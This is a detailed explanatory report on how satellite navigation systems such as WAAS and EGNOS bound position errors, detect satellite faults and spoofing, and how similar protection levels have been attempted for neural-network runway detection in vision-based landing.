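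Designers leave out threats they judge physically impossible or extremely improbable, and that judgement can become outdated. Walter, Wang and Blanch note in *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing* that the original designs had no protection against spoofing (false signals that a receiver accepts as real) because nobody considered it a significant threat at the time.

The panel also changed what a passed test could justify. Ordinary GPS correction services assume that everything is healthy unless a check fails, but WAAS has to allow for faults slightly too small for its monitors to detect. Its broadcast bounds are therefore about three times as large as normal errors would require.

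A system that looks safe with one set of satellites can be unsafe with another. Walter and colleagues give the example of a receiver with eight satellites in view and a vertical protection level of 33.3 metres. If it loses one satellite near the horizon, the protection level rises to 48.6 metres, still under the 50-metre limit for that operation. But the loss also changes how much weight the receiver gives each remaining satellite. A 25-metre error on one of them then shifts the calculated height by about 50 metres, up from about 4.

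To see how common this was, they simulated 3,726 satellite geometries. In all but two, dropping satellites changed the influence of at least one remaining satellite by more than 40%. They then added an error to the most affected satellite in each case. On a Stanford diagram, the results showed no obvious problem with every satellite in use but were plainly unsafe with the smaller sets. WAAS therefore checks the error on each satellite as well as the final position. The 25-metre error is more than ten standard deviations for that one satellite, so an individual check would easily catch it.

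Finally, the panel warned that personal experience reveals little about risks below 1 in 10,000, because even a professional pilot flies at most tens of thousands of approaches, mostly in ordinary conditions. Even a fault that occurs once a century has about a 1 in 900,000 chance of occurring in any given hour, which is more than ten times 10⁻⁷.

### Rare errors and wider Gaussians

Measured errors usually follow a Gaussian curve quite well near the middle but less well in the tails, the rare large errors on which integrity depends. Conditions change, so a long record mixes quiet periods with disturbed ones, and the mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

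Walter and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 simulated errors, 2,900 drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 from one with a standard deviation of 2. If the unit is a metre, the whole set has a standard deviation of about 1.05 metres. A Gaussian with that standard deviation gives an excellent estimate of the limit that contains 95% of errors. But it predicts that errors will exceed 5.6 metres (5.33 standard deviations) about once in ten million times, whereas errors from the actual mixture exceed that distance about once in 5,800 times.

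Designers deal with this by overbounding. They replace the unknown distribution with a Gaussian wide enough to give every large error at least as much probability as it really has:

P(|error| > x) ≤ P(|Gaussian error| > x)

The Gaussian can fit the errors poorly as long as it overstates the probability of large ones. In the example, a standard deviation of 2 metres covers both conditions. The receiver can then combine the variances of different errors with the usual formula, provided the designers have also allowed for errors that tend to push in the same direction.

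Choosing the width is difficult because the designer needs to know about errors too rare to appear in the data. More data from the same conditions may not help. Walter and colleagues say that nobody can know the true distribution to 10⁻⁷, so the panel had to accept a model based on physical knowledge, measurements and simulation together.

Designers can use physics to work out where to look for bad conditions. Solar activity disturbs the ionosphere and follows an 11-year cycle, so a few quiet weeks of data would miss the worst disturbances. WAAS's designers collected measurements near the solar maximum, found severe storm behaviour they had not adequately characterised, and collected more data. Reflected signals are worse when a satellite is low in the sky, so the designers can separate the data by elevation to keep the good measurements from hiding the bad ones.

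This is hard to do for a neural network. Engineers can identify conditions that make its errors worse, such as darkness or rain in a runway image, but they have no physical theory they can use to list all such conditions or bound the error in each.

### A separate checker

WAAS's safety case also depends on only part of its software. The untrusted filter runs in a Corrections Processor, while the monitors that set the error bounds run in a separate Safety Processor. According to *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, the Safety Processor screens the raw measurements again. Two further monitors then check whether the bounds hold for each satellite and for the positions of the reference stations. If they find a problem, they can enlarge the bounds or mark a satellite as unusable.

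A mistake in the filter can therefore make a correction less accurate without making the final position unsafe, as long as the Safety Processor gives the correction a large enough bound. Engineers can concentrate their proof on the Safety Processor, but they still have to show that its software is correct and that faulty reference receivers can't cause errors in both processors at once.

The same division could be useful for AI. A developer might not need to prove much about a large model if a simpler checker could reliably bound the error in its answers. Such a checker would be hard to build, because the Safety Processor can compare against antennas at surveyed positions, while a checker for AI outputs may have no equivalent source of truth.

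### Where the fault probabilities come from

Counting does help with one part of the calculation, the probability that a satellite is faulty. In the spoofing paper, Walter and colleagues list the GPS commitments to aviation. The probability that any given satellite is faulty must be at most 10⁻⁵, and the probability that one cause has affected several satellites must be at most 10⁻⁸. A satellite is faulty if its clock and orbit error is more than 4.42 times the standard deviation it broadcasts, which is usually a threshold of 10.6 metres.

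From 2008 to 2025 they count nine faults, none of them simultaneous. The textbook's count of five covered a shorter period. The largest error was 448 metres, in June 2012, and all the others were below 50 metres. The GPS commitment is no more than one new fault per satellite in 100,000 hours. For about 30 satellites over 18 years, that would allow roughly 47 faults, well above the nine counted.

The record is much weaker evidence about simultaneous faults. With none in 18 years, or about 158,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2 in 100,000 per hour. The commitment is 1 in 100 million per hour, nearly 2,000 times lower. The record is consistent with that figure but too short to establish it, so the figure has to rest on how the United States operates the satellites.

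Galileo's commitment is weaker, allowing a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a fault that affects several satellites. That is far above a 10⁻⁷ budget, so a receiver that relies on Galileo alone must account for such faults.

As with the five height instruments, designers multiply the probability of a fault by the chance of missing it. If each of ten GPS satellites has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a fault among them is about 10⁻⁴. Missing 1 fault in 1,000 then gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷ for an undetected fault. Engineers can investigate each number separately, whereas observing the product directly would take tens of millions of trials.

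The designers also multiply probabilities, which went wrong for the three versions of a program, but they don't assume that the satellite and the monitor fail independently. They calculate the chance that the monitor misses a fault, given that the fault is already present and is the size hardest to catch. This still relies on the threat model being complete, and an unlisted fault could be more probable than the whole budget allows.

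### Average risk and specific risk

Aviation requires the risk to be at most 10⁻⁷ for an approach at the worst time and place where the system is declared available, not just on average over all approaches in a year. A lower risk at one airport or time of day can't offset a risk above that limit at another.

The 3,000 simulated errors show the difference. Suppose they represent a system that is in a disturbed condition one-thirtieth of the time. A designer could choose a bound that meets the requirement on average, or a larger one that meets it in both conditions:

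| Condition | Standard deviation | Risk with a 9.35 m bound | Risk with a 10.66 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (29/30 of the time) | 1 m | negligible | negligible |
| Disturbed (1/30 of the time) | 2 m | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average | | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the smaller bound, someone flying in the disturbed condition faces about 30 times the permitted risk. An AI system's score on a test set averages over the same kind of difference. If dusk images make up 1% of the test, a runway detector that fails on one image in 10,000 overall could fail on one in 100 at dusk.

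Aviation still lets designers average over a condition that is both rare and random, according to Walter and colleagues' account of the panel. It must be rare so that the same users don't meet it repeatedly, and random so that nobody could have predicted or observed it and withdrawn the service.

Ionospheric storms are certain to happen and WAAS can observe them, so it must meet 10⁻⁷ during a storm. But the short period between the start of a storm and its detection is rare and unpredictable, so designers may take its low probability into account. They can't do this with a fixed antenna error that affects the same place every day, even if its direction was originally random, because the people who regularly fly there would face the extra risk each time.

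This approach, called specific risk, makes the bounds large. Pullen and colleagues argue that many users on land and at sea should use average risk instead. They estimate that protection levels could then be two to five times smaller. For a boat entering a marina, the horizontal bound might fall from 18 metres to 7, which could determine whether the system is useful.

They also think that specific risk can distort safety work. In one airport-based system, a particular combination of ionospheric conditions could cause a 40-metre error. They think its probability was almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach, yet designers had to enlarge the bounds to protect against it, which reduced the service's availability. Work on such cases can also distract from more likely problems, such as a shared defect that makes several receivers fail together. Using an average also lets users decide how much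 risk to accept, instead of building aviation's caution into the probability.

The evidence comes from 4.25 billion one-second measurements made at WAAS stations between 2004 and 2010. For each quarter, researchers compared the largest error with the protection level at that moment. On average, the protection level was more than five times as large as the error. Because neighbouring measurements are similar, the researchers estimate that the record contains between 28 million and 140 million independent samples. By the rule of three, that is about enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, but WAAS had already been in service for several years by the time this much data existed.

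It supports only an average, however, and only for conditions like those in the years studied. Most of those years fell in the quiet part of the solar cycle, between the peaks of about 2001 and 2014. The estimate also treats stations as independent, although one storm can affect many at once. Pullen and colleagues call their smaller bounds preliminary and say engineers would have to redo the full safety analysis before anyone relied on them.

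## How are satellite faults and spoofing detected, and how fast?

Suppose the clock on one GPS satellite jumps by the equivalent of 20 metres while an aircraft is descending through cloud using EGNOS, and the aircraft's calculated height is then wrong by more than its protection level. The crew must receive a warning within six seconds. No rule sets a deadline if the error comes instead from a ground transmitter imitating the satellites.

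### Six seconds, step by step

Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, describe how EGNOS spends its allowance. The network gets 5.2 seconds and the receiver 0.8. (ICAO's test of the protection level uses the same 5.2 seconds.)

The ground stations measure each satellite once a second. If the clock jumps just after a measurement, nearly a second passes before any station can detect the change. The stations then send their measurements to a processing centre, which has 750 milliseconds to compute new error bounds. One part of the centre writes the message and a separate part checks it. An uplink station waits for the start of the next whole second, then sends the message to a geostationary satellite. The message takes a second to transmit, because it contains 250 bits and the link carries 250 bits a second, and the receiver can't use any of it until the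 last bit arrives.

| Step | Longest time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next measurement | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Check, compute and carry data between sites | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Wait for the next broadcast | 1.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Broadcast the message | 1.0 s | 5.2 s |
| Decode it and warn the crew | 0.8 s | 6.0 s |

The 2.2 seconds is what remains of the network's share after the other steps.

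The time-to-alert count starts when the position error exceeds the protection level, which may be well after the fault begins. A clock that drifts by a metre a minute, as two GPS clocks have done, gives the network several minutes to detect the fault before the count starts, but a sudden jump does not.

The network spends more than half of its alert time waiting and broadcasting, so faster computers alone would not help much. Renazé and colleagues estimate that processing data faster, measuring more often and replacing slow satellite links between sites could cut the total to about 4 seconds without any change to receivers. A shorter alert message, sent as soon as it is ready, could cut it to about 2.5 seconds, but only for aircraft with redesigned receivers. Users want faster alerts so they can fly approaches with a decision height below 200 feet, for which the target is 1.5 to 5 seconds.

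### Why the allowance differs between phases of flight

An airliner on a normal approach flies at about 70 metres a second and descends at nearly 4. From a decision height of 200 feet, or 61 metres, it would reach the level of the runway in about 17 seconds. It descends 22 metres in six seconds. In the 15 seconds allowed near an airport before the approach begins, it would descend 55 metres, nearly all of its remaining height.

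Over an ocean, an aircraft has no terrain close below it, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft far away. A position error rarely puts it in danger within five minutes, so a slower warning is acceptable.

*ETSO-C146e* (2018), a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approval order for receivers, shows the same difference. EASA classes a wrong position en route as a "major" failure. On an approach with vertical guidance, losing the position is also major, but misleading position data is "hazardous", the more serious class.

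### False signals that fit together

The six-second warning system monitors the satellites, but spoofing affects the signals that reach the aircraft. A ground station hundreds of kilometres away still receives the genuine signals, so it detects no fault and the network sends no warning.

The receiver's own RAIM test may not help either. When all five height instruments in the earlier example read 10 metres too high, the residuals did not change. A spoofer can exploit this by transmitting the signals that a receiver would pick up in another place. All the distances fit that place, so the test passes. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes a detector from the aerospace company Honeywell. Its engineers assume that false signals may be consistent with one another and that neither RAIM nor Advanced RAIM will then detect them.

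Designers could leave such patterns out of the original threat models because several satellites would have to fail together with matching errors. The GPS commitment of 10⁻⁸ for shared faults doesn't apply when someone produces the pattern deliberately, and attacks on AI systems raise the same difficulty. Past records of spoofing are a poor substitute for that figure, because the chance of meeting a spoofer depends on where there is a war and what the combatants decide to do.

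Many real attacks are cruder than this. A receiver may lock on to a mixture of real and false signals, and RAIM then has a chance of detecting the conflict. According to *GNSS Anti-Jam Systems for Civil Aviation* (Stanisak and Musmann, 2026), most reported spoofing produces wildly implausible positions, which pilots can usually handle despite the added workload. A spoofer who tailored the signals to one aircraft could in theory steer it off course.

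Stanisak and Musmann distinguish spoofing from jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellite signals. A jammed receiver loses its position, and the crew can tell. Jamming therefore mainly threatens availability and continuity, while spoofing threatens integrity.

### False correction messages

A spoofer can also forge the SBAS messages that correct GPS signals, without altering the signals themselves. The protection level depends on the same messages, so a forged message can shift the calculated position and shrink the protection level at the same time.

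Walter and colleagues calculated that false corrections could put a measured distance off by about 650 metres on L1, the frequency that aircraft receivers use today, and by about 250 metres on L5, a newer frequency. The message format allows very large corrections because its designers had to cope with Selective Availability, a deliberate degradation of GPS that the United States has long since ended.

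The forged messages also determine which satellites the receiver uses and how much weight each one gets. Normally, a distance error produces a position error less than three times as large. Walter and colleagues simulated a day of satellite geometries over North America and tried every subset of satellites that could pass alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 vertically. In the worst cases, the position error was about 50 times the distance error on L1 and 25 times on L5. Multiplying the distance errors by these factors gives position errors of up to 32 kilometres on L1 and 6 kilometres on L5, while the receiver still reports that the service is available. The study calculated these worst cases and did not test them by feeding false messages to a real receiver.

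They propose two checks, both of which assume that the GPS signals themselves are genuine.

The simpler check limits the size of the corrections. From 2008 to 2025 the second-largest GPS satellite error at any moment never exceeded 5.64 metres, so large corrections to several satellites at once are suspicious. The receiver takes the correction cⱼ for each satellite, subtracts the median correction to remove any shared clock offset, and tests whether

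|cⱼ − median(c)| > 4.42 √(σ²(GPS) + σ²(SBAS))

The two variances are the error estimates that GPS and the SBAS broadcast for that satellite. If two or more satellites exceed the threshold, the receiver stops using that SBAS signal. If only one does, and its correction is also more than 30 metres from the median, the receiver drops that satellite.

False alarms should be rare. On a typical day, the second-largest correction from WAAS stayed below 1.3, against a threshold of 4.42, and the highest figure from five other systems was just above 2. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* points out that manufacturers could therefore choose a stricter threshold. As proposed, the check still allows distance errors of about 30 metres, which the worst satellite geometries can turn into position errors of more than a kilometre. Errors could be larger still, because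 some types of correction are not checked.

For the second check, the receiver computes another position without SBAS, using RAIM or Advanced RAIM. The distance between the two positions should not exceed the sum of their protection levels unless at least one position is faulty. This check takes more computing but covers every kind of false correction.

| | L1 service | L5 service |
|---|---|---|
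| No check | up to 32 km | up to 6 km |
| Limit on corrections | 300 to 1,500 m | 150 to 750 m |
| Comparison of positions | about 300 m horizontally, 1 km vertically | below 80 m horizontally, 150 m vertically |

The last row shows the largest gaps that would pass. The true error could be larger because the second position also has an error.

Either check would be a great improvement, and the first could reach existing receivers as a software update. But neither would guarantee that the protection level bounds the error. The smallest error in the table is still twice the 40-metre horizontal limit, and the receiver could still display a protection level well below that error. Walter and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the checks as a stopgap until receivers can verify who sent a message.

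### Why authentication will take years

With message authentication, the SBAS provider would attach a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the receiver would reject any message without a valid one. It is difficult to fit signatures into a link that carries 250 bits a second and is already busy without disrupting existing receivers. Both providers and equipment makers have to change their systems. Walter and colleagues expect the standards to take several more years, and deployment longer than that.

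The timetable of RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is consistent with this. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2025) for its satellite navigation committee include "provisions" for SBAS authentication in a standard due in June 2027, but leave additional requirements to a later revision. The 2027 standard is also meant to cover the signatures that Galileo already attaches to its navigation data.

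A signature proves who wrote a message, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. Authentication therefore stops forged corrections, but an attacker could still mislead a receiver by replaying a recording of a genuine signal, because the recording would carry a valid signature.

### How common interference is

ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events of all kinds from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Boeing has more detailed figures for 2025 and 2026 from software it installed on its aircraft to log GPS problems automatically. The software compares the GPS position with the inertial system's, the GPS altitude with air pressure, and the GPS date with an independent count.

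*GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation to ICAO, covers 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, nearly all by Boeing 777s. Software logged interference symptoms on 90,532 of them, about 30%. Of the affected flights, 72% lost GPS, which suggests jamming. Another 19% had position errors and 9% had date or time errors, which suggest spoofing. The overall interference rate was 77% in the airspace around Ankara and 52% around Helsinki. Long-haul aircraft cross more of these regions than most aircraft do, so 30% is probably too high for aviation as a whole.

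*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, by Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, reports that from August 2025 to January 2026 about 31% of affected flights had all three kinds of symptom and about 28% only lost GPS. The 31% is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 9% for date and time errors. Spoofing may have become more common, but the earlier percentages add up to 100, so Boeing may have counted each of those flights in only one category.

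Both receivers had fully recovered before landing on nearly 81% of flights that had only lost GPS, compared with 37% of flights that had all three kinds of symptom. False signals can thus keep affecting a receiver long after the aircraft has left the area.

None of these counts can include spoofing too subtle for the software to detect. They also can't cleanly separate jamming from spoofing, because spoofers often jam first.

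Jamming is also dangerous. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise disabled its GPS, though that sequence alone does not establish that the jamming caused the crash. More recently, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) described a disruption on 9 November 2026.

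### Checking against something the spoofer can't reach

An aircraft's inertial system measures acceleration and rotation, and radio signals can't alter its readings. If GPS shows a turn that the inertial system did not measure, one of the two is wrong.

Honeywell's engineers tested their inertial detector in simulated flights starting from 380 places across the northern hemisphere. It reliably detected a sudden position shift of 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres). They could claim 99% success in detecting a false change in speed only when the change reached about 50 metres a second. Gradual acceleration away from the true path was hardest to detect. In the worst version of that test, the success rate was 93%, below the 99% target, though the engineers think such an attack would be extremely difficult to carry out.

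These detection rates are useful in a cockpit but fall far short of an integrity requirement. If one approach in a hundred met a false signal capable of causing a dangerous error, a detector could miss only one in 100,000 of those signals and stay within a budget of 10⁻⁷, whereas a detector with 99% success misses one in 100. The 556-metre shift is also far beyond the 40-metre limit for a guided approach.

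The comparison can also fail because many inertial systems use GPS to correct their own drift. Stanisak and Musmann warn that in some of these systems, false GPS data can quickly corrupt the combined position without the system being able to detect it, and that most pilots don't know the inertial system and GPS are connected.

*Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas* (Blanch, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a bound that holds during an attack. Real satellite signals arrive from different directions, whereas false signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction, and two antennas a known distance apart can detect the difference. For each set of signals the spoofer might have captured, Blanch and colleagues calculate how much error could escape the test. They then derive a protection level much as RAIM does for satellite faults. In Norwegian field trials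 in September 2024, with antennas about 20 metres apart, the test detected every large error the spoofer caused.

They describe their earlier version as, to their knowledge, the first rigorous attempt to evaluate integrity under spoofing. The bound assumes a single transmitter, so it doesn't cover attacks that use several transmitters in different places. It applies to the risk once an attack is under way, so no one has to guess how often attacks occur.

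### What manufacturers and regulators have done

Boeing is certifying both receiver software that better resists spoofing and changes to the terrain warning system. Murphy reports that a European task force judged false terrain warnings the most severe risk in the cockpit, because they can make pilots climb suddenly in busy airspace. Boeing's *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (2025) mentions turning spoofing into denial of service. The position would then be unavailable rather than misleading.

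EASA has approved an adjustable antenna that suppresses signals from the direction of a jammer. Stanisak and Musmann, whose company installed it, call this the first such approval for a civil aircraft. The approval required a special safety assessment because no standard yet covers these antennas. Murphy lists protecting integrity while one is active as a major unsolved issue.

Ground monitoring is also incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* adds that the FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them, and that officials blamed budget constraints.

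No current receiver standard sets a maximum probability of missing a spoofed signal, or a time limit for detecting one. Stanisak and Musmann write that certification standards contain no mandatory requirements or tests for unlawful interference. EASA's order added a section on spoofing to the existing standard, but the section gives manufacturers advice and "no new requirements". RTCA's *DO-401* (2023) classifies types of spoofing in an appendix for information only, and authorities can't use that edition to approve equipment for production. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for GNSS Aided Inertial Systems* (2020) propose a procedure for documenting how well a product detects false input. Honeywell followed this procedure. A manufacturer can use it to support a claimed detection rate, but no rule sets a minimum rate.

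According to Murphy's presentation, misleading guidance can occur on today's aircraft without a warning, and the existing cross-checks between sensors were designed for signal failures, so their effectiveness is "unquantified for spoofing". The 2027 standard is supposed to include robustness against jamming and spoofing "to the extent practicable". ICAO and the standards bodies have agreed that the next generation of receivers should be more robust, but according to an article in Inside GNSS, they still have to define what that means.

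## Has anyone computed protection levels for a learned model?

Researchers have computed protection levels for a car's camera using real driving images, and for an aircraft's camera in simulation, with an assumed fault rate. The aircraft case, vision-based landing, is the closer match to satellite navigation. A neural network finds the runway in a camera image, and the aircraft's position is calculated from the runway's location in the image. A radio spoofer can't alter the image, so a camera could provide an independent check when satellite signals are false. The task also suits the navigation method unusually well because its errors are measured in pixels and metres, and aviation already has limits for position errors in metres.

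### From four corners to a position

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage method for estimating a camera's position and orientation from an image of a runway. A detector draws a box around the runway and crops the image to it. A second network finds the pixels where features such as the runway's four corners appear. A solver then uses the real coordinates of those corners to find the position and orientation from which a camera would see them at those pixels.

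Each corner supplies two measurements, one horizontal and one vertical, so four corners give eight. The solver has six unknowns, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation, and so needs only six measurements. The two extra measurements take the place of surplus satellites.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the second stage and added a check based on RAIM. They trained on 10,093 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway images, and validated on 1,261. They cropped each image around the known runway, so their results don't include mistakes a first-stage detector would make.

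RAIM divides each measurement by the standard deviation of its noise. A satellite receiver gets that figure from engineering models, but here the network has to supply it. For each coordinate, the network gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where y is the true coordinate. The first term makes an error costly if the network gave it a small σ. The second stops the network from avoiding that cost by making every σ large.

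The most accurate version had a mean error of 0.5 pixels. The version used for the remaining tests averaged 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.46 for the same network with a conventional output layer. Its uncertainty estimates matched the errors well but were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%.

These results may somewhat overstate performance because the team split the images at random. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who used the same dataset in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found images of any one runway so similar that a random split would leak information from training into validation. They therefore put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set.

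In one image, Valentin and colleagues' network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the residuals were large and the check rejected the image. They then simulated the same error across the validation set, and the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. But this test covered only one type of fault at one size, and a protection level depends on the faults that are just small enough to pass the check.

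They also warn that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors, such as those of the five height instruments that all read 10 metres too high. For example, if there were two identical parallel runways, a network could pick the wrong one and still locate all four of its corners perfectly. The residuals would be tiny, but the position would be wrong by the distance between the runways.

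### The protection levels

In 2026, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues computed how large an error could escape such a check. They simulated a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, seen from 1 kilometre before its near end and 150 metres up. Each pixel coordinate had independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. They set the risk budget at 10⁻⁵ and assumed a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ for each corner.

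With four corners, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 400 metres. If one corner is suspect, the other three give six measurements for six unknowns, so there are no spare measurements to check the result. Distance is also hard to judge from a head-on view. In the simulated camera image, the near end of the runway is about 370 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in that width changes the implied distance by nearly 3 metres. The far end is only about 90 pixels wide, and the same error there changes the implied distance by more than 40 metres.

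More points along the runway edges help greatly. The second group of results below comes from a separate simulation at 2 kilometres, on a normal 3-degree descent.

| Case | Along track | Across track and vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km away, 4 points | over 400 m | |
| 1 km away, 20 points | about 32 m | |
| 1 km away, 30 points | below 26 m | |
| 2 km away, 4 points | over 700 m | 24 to 52 m |
| 2 km away, 4 points, orientation known | below 140 m | about 2.5 m and 6 m |

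For a Category I approach, the alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 10 to 35 metres vertically. The four-corner system exceeds the horizontal limit by a factor of ten. With twenty points, the along-track bound is within 40 metres, but the horizontal limit covers along-track and cross-track errors together. If another instrument, such as an inertial system, supplies the orientation, the vertical bound at 2 kilometres is within even the strictest limit, but the along-track bound is still too large.

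The comparison with aviation limits is generous for three reasons. The simulation's risk budget is 50 times ICAO's 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. An aircraft on a 3-degree path would be less than half as high at 1 kilometre as in the simulation, and the flatter view could make distance harder to judge. The method also treats the geometry as linear near the estimated position, which is a doubtful approximation for an error of 400 metres when the runway is 1 kilometre away.

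Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also worked out that the bound is proportional to the pixel noise. As the number of points n grows, the noise term shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the fault term as n^(−3/4). The noise term eventually dominates, and halving the bound then takes four times as many points.

Because of the first rule, if a network's uncertainty estimates are too low, its protection level is too low as well. Increasing every σ by 20%, as Valentin and colleagues suggest for their network, would raise the twenty-point bound from 32 to about 38 metres. But that correction is based only on errors common enough to appear in validation. The noise term assumes that errors follow a Gaussian curve out to about 4.6 standard deviations, which Gaussian noise exceeds about five times in a million. The validation set has only about 10,000 corner coordinates, too few to confirm that assumption.

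### The missing fault rate

The fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner is an assumption. For GPS, designers can base this probability on a published commitment and years of operating records. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable fault model for a network that locates runway corners. Without one, the formula still gives a protection level in metres, but nobody can say how often the true error will exceed it.

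The assumption becomes more important with a stricter budget. Four corners can form six pairs, so the probability of a double fault is about

6 × (10⁻⁴)² = 6 × 10⁻⁸

With four corners, the check can't cover double faults, because two healthy corners supply only four measurements for six unknowns. The whole double-fault probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸ therefore counts against the budget. It is less than 1% of a budget of 10⁻⁵, but 60% of a budget of 10⁻⁷.

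If the remaining 4 × 10⁻⁸ is again divided equally between noise and single faults, the check can miss at most 1 single fault in 20,000, instead of 1 in 80. Even so, the protection level rises by slightly less than a quarter if the false-alarm rate stays the same. But if the real fault rate were 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, double faults alone would use up the entire budget, leaving no finite bound. A designer would therefore have to know the fault rate to within about 30%, and nobody has measured it yet.

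Twenty points would solve this problem if faults were independent. The check could then cover pairs of faults, and the probability of three or more would be about 10⁻⁹, or 1% of the stricter budget. But all twenty points come from one network processing one image. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, and that could displace ten points at once. The other ten would lie on a straight line, which isn't enough to determine both position and orientation. Satellite designers can guard against shared faults by adding a second constellation.

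A fault rate of 10⁻⁴ is far easier to measure than one of 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, 30,000 corners, or 7,500 images, without a fault would be enough. Valentin and colleagues' validation set contains 5,044 corners. Even if none were faulty, the upper bound would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the assumed rate. The images would also have to be independent, which is difficult when many show the same runway. A rate averaged over clear days would be a poor guide to the rate at dusk or in rain. The LARD training images are synthetic, and Valentin and colleagues say their system needs further study on real ones.

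The closest thing to a measured rate comes from the first stage of the task, detecting the runway. Dario and colleagues tested a small detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen in training. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of their combined area. About 20% of images were wrong. This was a strict test of a small model, and a loose box is a different error from a misidentified corner, but 20% is so far above 0.01% that the lower figure needs evidence.

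They then added three monitors. One checked that the aircraft's position and orientation were within the range the system was designed for, and another looked for unusual brightness, saturation or detail in the image. The third compared the detector's internal values with those from correct detections. Together the monitors rejected 41% of all images, including about half of those with wrong results but also many good ones. About 18% of the accepted images still had wrong results, only slightly less than the original 20%.

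The monitors did better on images the team had deliberately degraded. For example, the image check rejected every heavily blurred image. In the thickest fog it caught nearly all the errors, but it also rejected good images amounting to 67% of the total. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The risk budget must also specify whether it applies to each image or to a whole approach. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate risk per image, whereas ICAO sets its limit per approach. Valentin and colleagues' networks process at least 30 images a second, or 4,500 in a 150-second approach. If each image had an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of being misleading, about 4% of approaches would contain at least one misleading image. Consecutive images are very similar, so the real figure should be lower, but calculating it requires knowing how long a fault lasts.

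*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), which proposes a way to track vehicles through road tunnels, calls an error bound a "candidate" until there is evidence of how often it holds and how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe. The runway figures are candidates in this sense. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say using them in operation would require a limit on the deployed network's fault rate and a check of its stated uncertainties.

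### Learning the bound from data

Another approach is to learn the size of the errors directly, without listing faults. Gupta and Gao (2021) did this in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* for a car that locates itself by comparing a camera image with a 3D map. Their network estimates how far an assumed position is from the true one and how uncertain that estimate is.

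The network's own uncertainty estimates were too small. Gupta and Gao used them alone to calculate bounds that should have failed 1% of the time, but the bounds failed about 5% of the time in the two horizontal directions. They therefore also ran the network from 24 nearby positions. If the network is working properly, all 24 results should point to the same true position, so disagreement among them suggests an error. Gupta and Gao combined the results into one probability distribution, giving outliers less weight, and read the protection level from its tails.

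This brought the failure rate down to about 1% on a driving sequence held out of training. But when they set a lower target risk, either the failure rate did not fall in proportion or the bounds and false alarms grew sharply. A 1% failure rate is 100,000 times a risk budget of 10⁻⁷. The false-alarm rate was also high, at 0.14 vertically and 0.40 or more horizontally, with alert limits of 0.85 to 1.5 metres chosen for road vehicles. They had also created the position errors artificially, within 2 metres of the truth, so the test contained no gross errors like the 184-metre one.

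Later work has used machine learning to adapt the bound to the surroundings. Isik, Petrunin and Tsourdos (2024), in *Machine learning-based environment-aware GNSS integrity monitoring for urban air mobility*, trained separate error models for suburbs, cities and streets between tall buildings. A drone's system identifies its surroundings and uses the matching model to compute a protection level for its satellite position. They report tighter bounds and better availability without a higher integrity risk, but their data came from simulation. The bound also depends on identifying the surroundings correctly, since a mistake could apply the suburban error model between tall buildings.

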